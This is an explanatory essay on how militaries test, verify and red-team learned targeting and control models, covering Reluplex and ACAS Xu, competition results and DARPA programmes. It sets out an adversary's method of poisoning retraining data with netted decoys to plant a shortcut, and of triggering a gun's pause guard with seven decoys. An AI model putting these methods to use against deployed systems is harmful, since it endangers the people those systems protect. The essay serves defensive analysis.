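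Testing rules can add further delay. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, requires more verification and testing when a weapon changes after its initial operational tests. Testers must rerun software checks to confirm that critical safety features still work and identify any new operating states. If the algorithms differ substantially from those that senior officials approved, the weapon needs a new senior review, which the deputy secretary can waive for urgent military need.

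These requirements suit hand-coded logic, in which an engineer can list the operating states and see which ones an edit has added. Retraining a detector may add no new state while changing its output on thousands of pictures. Ruling out a one-in-a-thousand failure takes about 3,000 cases, which a computer can run in minutes but which would take 150 days at 20 live flights a day. An owner who updates every week will have to rely mostly on simulation and stored pictures, which contain only the attacks somebody has already thought of.

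### When the enemy supplies the training data

Retraining a model on combat footage gives the enemy a way to poison its training data, because the enemy chooses part of what the footage shows. Fixed logic did not carry this risk, since an aircrew that released flares in a certain pattern could not change how the same missiles would behave a month later. The missiles' designers might draw the wrong conclusion from the flares, but they would have to write the mistaken rule themselves and might notice the error.

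An army could use decoys to plant a new weakness during retraining. Suppose it drapes orange netting over 300 decoys and keeps the netting off its real vehicles. The drones' owner discovers the decoys, labels them correctly and trains the next model on 300 pictures of them and 700 of real vehicles. The model can get all 1,000 pictures right by checking only for netting. If it learns to do that, the army can put the netting on its tanks once the model is in service, and the model will classify them as decoys.

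The army does this without accessing its opponent's computers, and every label in the training data is correct. But it has to expose 300 decoys, keep its own crews from using the netting too early, and guess when the new model will reach the front. The model's owner might also collect pictures of netting from elsewhere or train the model to use additional features. A tester who thinks of netting could add it to pictures of real tanks and see within minutes whether the score drops.

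People can fall for the same method. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before October 1973, and Israeli analysts thought the real attack preparations were another exercise.

No public report appears to document anyone poisoning a weapon's model in wartime. Maurin hypothesizes that a false signature may work during a "window of first exposure," but this would fool the current model rather than corrupt the next one. Ukraine could use the market for strike videos to sell or leak misleading footage, but there is no evidence that it has.

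An opponent's material can easily enter a training set, as it did with KataGo. Wang's team gave Wu records of the attacker's games to train on, and Wu later added positions from the newer attacks. The team was helping him, but an enemy could have left out its best attack or supplied only one variant. A drone maker could avoid this risk by training only on pictures it took itself, but those would not include the enemy's latest camouflage.

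## Who finds the weakness first, the owner or the adversary?

The designers of the first heat-seeking missiles knew from the start that another hot object might draw the missile away, because they had designed it to chase heat. Opposing aircrews had to discover this for themselves. The owner of a learned policy doesn't have that advantage. KataGo's developer had the weights, the code and as many practice games as he wanted, but he learned of the ring flaw from outside researchers.

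The contrast isn't absolute, because whoever wrote the three rules for the ship's gun might overlook the hovering helicopter. But a colleague could spot the mistake by reading the rules, whereas the owner of a network has to search for its flaws, much as the adversary does. The owner can run tests, prove mathematically that certain failures cannot happen, or have friendly staff attack the system.

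### Three thousand clean tests

Suppose the owner draws 3,000 radar tracks at random from a large collection, and the trained gun handles every one correctly. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of such a clean result would be

$$(1-p)^{3000},$$

which is about 5 per cent when $p$ is 1 in 1,000. The testers can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, $n$ tests without a failure put the limit at $3/n$, so 30,000 clean tests would lower it to 1 in 10,000.

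This limit holds only if the gun meets each kind of track as often as it appears in the collection. Suppose training has left a gap, and the gun does not respond to any object flying at between 680 and 720 metres per second. If only one track in 10,000 falls in this band, a test with 3,000 tracks will miss the gap 74 per cent of the time. The testers' claim will still be true, because the gun fails on only one track in 10,000. But an adversary who learns of the gap can set every missile to fly at 700 metres per second, and the gun will fail every time.

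In symbols, the failure rate is

$$\sum_x D(x)\,f(x),$$

where $D(x)$ is how often input $x$ occurs and $f(x)$ is 1 if the gun fails on it and 0 otherwise. Random testing estimates this sum for the owner's choice of $D$. In combat the adversary partly chooses $D$, and can put all the weight on a single input that fails.

The owner can do better by testing speeds chosen at random, all equally likely, between 100 and 1,000 metres per second. The gap covers 40 of those 900 metres per second, so 66 tests have a 95 per cent chance of finding it. This works because speed is one of only three inputs. The same method would fail for a camera, since nearly all possible pictures are meaningless noise and a random sample of them would contain no tanks.

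### A proof for every input

Formal verification means proving that a system has some property for every input in a stated range. Many networks are built from nodes that compute $\max(0,z)$, which passes on a positive number and turns a negative one into zero. A network with two such nodes can produce the gap in the gun's coverage. With the speed $v$ in hundreds of metres per second, let the score be

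$$s=\max(0,\,v-7)+\max(0,\,7-v)-0.2$$

and let the gun engage when $s$ is above zero. The owner wants to prove that it engages at every speed between 1 and 10.

Below 7, only the second node is active, so $s=6.8-v$. Above 7, only the first is active, so $s=v-7.2$. Because both are straight lines, the verifier can easily calculate that the score is zero or less from 6.8 to 7.2, and it reports a counterexample, such as 7.0. If training had produced +0.2 instead of −0.2, the score would never reach zero, and the verifier would have proved the property for all speeds, including those nobody had tested.

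A network with 300 such nodes has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive nodes, a number with 91 digits. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program that skips most of them. The program starts from a standard method for solving linear inequalities and lets some nodes temporarily break the $\max$ rule. It then repairs these nodes one by one, and considers a node's active and inactive cases separately only when that node keeps needing repair.

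They tried it on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Developers had trained 45 small networks to replace the table, and together they took up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and both speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: a weak or strong turn to either side, and "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

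Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none had failed, this would have bounded the failure rate only at about 1 in 500,000, and only for encounters like the simulated ones. A finer grid of tests could still miss a fault that lies between two grid points. With 200 values for each of the five inputs, one network would need 320 billion tests, which would take nearly four days at a million a second.

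Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. They proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never report "clear of conflict" in certain encounters where the other aircraft is straight ahead. The eighth property failed. It required that, when the aircraft have a large vertical separation and the previous advice was a weak left turn, the network either repeat that advice or report "clear of conflict". After about 11 hours, the program found an input for which the network did neither. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy with the table, so the program confirmed a known flaw. The developers planned to retrain the network.

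Another property failed on 35 of the 36 networks for which the program reached an answer, but the researchers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the property didn't account for this. Verification can therefore expose mistakes in the specification as well as in the networks.

Unlike random tests, a correct proof also covers the inputs that an adversary picks. But engineers must first state the property they want to prove. This was feasible for ACAS Xu, because its inputs are quantities with plain meanings and the table shows what the advice should be. No one can write a formula that covers all the pictures containing a tank, so for image networks researchers usually try to prove something narrower, such as that the answer for one particular picture stays the same if every pixel changes by up to a small amount. A camouflage pattern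 changes some pixels by a large amount, so such a proof does not cover it.

The proof also assumes that the network's inputs are accurate. If an adversary sends a false position to a collision-avoidance system, the system may give advice that suits an encounter that isn't happening.

### What size of network can engineers verify?

Verification tools have improved a lot since 2017. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that three tools answered all 186 questions about the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. These included the questions on which Reluplex had run out of time. The table shows how the winning tool did on these and some larger networks.

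| Network | Parameters | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 of 200 |
| Image classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |
| Image classifier with 200 classes | 3.6 million | 175 of 200 |
| VGG-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Difficulty clearly depends on more than a network's size, since the tool did worst on transformers with under 80,000 parameters. It also depends on what the engineers ask. For example, some questions about VGG-16 allowed only one pixel to change. The benchmark's makers had removed easy questions for the transformers and the two middle sizes of classifier, so those scores understate how well the tool does on typical questions.

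The competition's closest match to a drone's camera software was a cut-down YOLO detector. The winning tool answered 61 of the 72 questions about it. The detector's input images were 52 by 52 pixels, while a modest 640 by 480 camera frame has about 114 times as many pixels.

Verification tools also make mistakes. One benchmark contained 50 false properties, each with a counterexample that was hard to find. The winning tool found all 50 counterexamples, but two other tools reported proofs for 12 and 18 of the properties. Kaulen and colleagues also discovered that some counterexamples worked on one computer and not on another, because the two rounded numbers differently. An owner who verifies a network on a server and then runs it on a drone's small computer might run into the same problem. (The next competition's date was 24–25 July 2026, according to VNN-COMP, so these scores may no longer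 be the best.)

Proving something about a whole flight is harder, because each decision changes what the network sees next. The verifier has to track a range of possible positions and speeds over time, alternating between the network and the physics of the vehicle. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 such problems and the four tools that teams applied to them. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car's acceleration, and the verifier must show that the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front starts to brake. In another, the networks come from a vertical counterpart of ACAS Xu and also have five hidden layers of 20 neurons.

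Two layers of that width have 400 weights between them, compared with 40,000 for the simulated pilots of Selmonaj and colleagues. The problems also restrict what the other vehicle may do. The car in front brakes in one set way, and the other aircraft holds a constant horizontal course. A proof about a dogfight would have to cover every manoeuvre open to the enemy pilot.

### Attacking one's own weapon

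An owner can also set up a red team, friendly staff who attack the system as an enemy would. With the weights, a simulator and earlier versions of the model to practise on, the team can run a search for weaknesses as long as the one against KataGo without losing any aircraft.

None of this helps unless someone is assigned to look for weaknesses. Waltzman and Szayna complained in 2019 that the team the Pentagon had set up two years earlier to spread machine learning through its operations had no explicit mandate to detect and counter deception. They also recommended a confidential way to report flaws in trained models, like the one computer emergency response teams offer for ordinary software.

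That same year, DARPA announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception), a programme on the problem. Its aims were to explain why models are vulnerable, develop defences against broad classes of attack rather than one attack at a time, and test those defences in realistic scenarios. Its public products include Armory, software for running attacks against defences under repeatable conditions, and APRICOT, a set of more than 1,000 photographs of scenes containing printed adversarial patterns. GARD also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library of attacks and defences that IBM had started. An adversary can download all of these too, but the owner can use them on the real model, while the adversary may have only a surrogate.

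A later DARPA programme, SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), aims to build and equip a red team that can attack whole AI-enabled battlefield systems, not just models, under operational conditions. Laboratory results may not hold in the field, since a pattern that works on an image file may fail on a Jeep. An army whose red team finds a flaw in a weapon already in service has good reason to keep it secret, so public reports are a poor guide to how often owners find flaws first.

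Owners can also build simulated attacks into training. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, trained several policies for a drone that must avoid moving obstacles. They trained each policy against a learned adversary that controlled part of the drone's actions, and varied the size of that part between policies. In flight, the software switches between policies based on how well each has worked, giving recent results more weight. In simulation, drones that switched had more conflict-free flights under attack than drones with a single fixed policy. The researchers designed the switching because defences prepared for known kinds of attack often work less well against new ones.

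An attacker who learned which disturbance makes the drone switch policies might cause that disturbance, then exploit the policy that takes over. This is conjecture about Panda and Guo's system, but simpler safeguards clearly have the same problem.

### A guard that the enemy can trigger

Owners who expect a network to have flaws they haven't found can put hand-coded limits around it. Suppose the ship's gun has this guard (the numbers are again invented):

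```
If the network orders more than six engagements within ten seconds,
stop firing for 30 seconds and alert the crew.
```

Suppose also that the network mistakes seabirds for missiles in a certain light, and nobody has noticed. When a flock flies past, the gun fires at six birds before the guard stops it. The guard would work equally well if the network started targeting friendly helicopters or reflections from the waves. The guard's designers need to know only that a sudden rush of engagements is suspicious, not what the network might get wrong.

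An adversary can cause the same rush with seven decoys. The gun fires at six of them, and the order to engage the seventh triggers the pause. A missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 7.5 kilometres during the 30-second pause. If it comes within the gun's 10-kilometre range just as the pause begins, the gun has ten seconds to stop it instead of 40. Seven decoys would cost less than $70,000 at the price of Russia's decoy drones. The adversary can find the right number by sending one more decoy on each raid until the gun pauses.

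The owner could let the gun switch to the three written rules instead of pausing. But the adversary could then trigger the switch and send in a drone at 45 metres per second, which the gun would not fire at under those rules. Randomly varying the length of the pause would make the missile harder to time, though some missiles would still arrive during a pause.

The guard does restore the owner's head start, which the missile designers also had. Its engineers know when they write it that seven decoys will trigger it. They can add a second gun that does not pause at the same time, or train the crew to take over within five seconds. They can also choose where to use the guard. Near a friendly airfield, a limit of six mistakes might save many lives, but on a ship facing a massed attack, the pause might be more dangerous than anything the network is likely to do.

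### How much does the owner's search help?

Suppose a weapon has 20 flaws worth exploiting, and the adversary has a 10 per cent chance of finding each one during a war. If the owner has fixed none of them, the adversary finds at least one with a probability of

$$1-0.9^{20}\approx 88\%.$$

If the owner has already found and fixed each flaw with a probability of 90 per cent, only 1 per cent of the flaws, on average, both survive and reach the adversary. The probability falls to

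$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 18\%.$$

With 200 flaws instead of 20, the figure is 87 per cent even after the owner's fixes. An owner who can search with little effort may therefore gain a great deal or very little, depending on the number of flaws. The many variants of the ring attack on KataGo suggest that this number can be large, at least for a network that plays Go.

The calculation assumes that the two sides search independently. If both run the same public tools on similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the owner's fixes will remove most of what the adversary would have found. The owner does much worse if the adversary finds flaws that the owner's simulator cannot show. The adversary sees how the weapon behaves in real mud and smoke, and knows what its own vehicles will look like next month, which the owner can only guess.

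Some armed forces may put more effort into this search than into building their own AI. An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence journal, argues that Australia cannot match American or Chinese spending and should specialise in breaking its adversaries' AI. It proposes exploiting these systems' dependence on data and predictability. A country that followed this advice could concentrate its experts on a few enemy weapons, while each owner has to divide its testers among all the weapons it fields.

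Weapons makers also have fewer people to help them find weaknesses. OpenAI could invite thousands of strangers to play against its Dota 2 system, but an arms company can't publish its targeting model and ask the public to attack it. It can still have soldiers try to get past the sensor, as the Marines did with their cardboard box.
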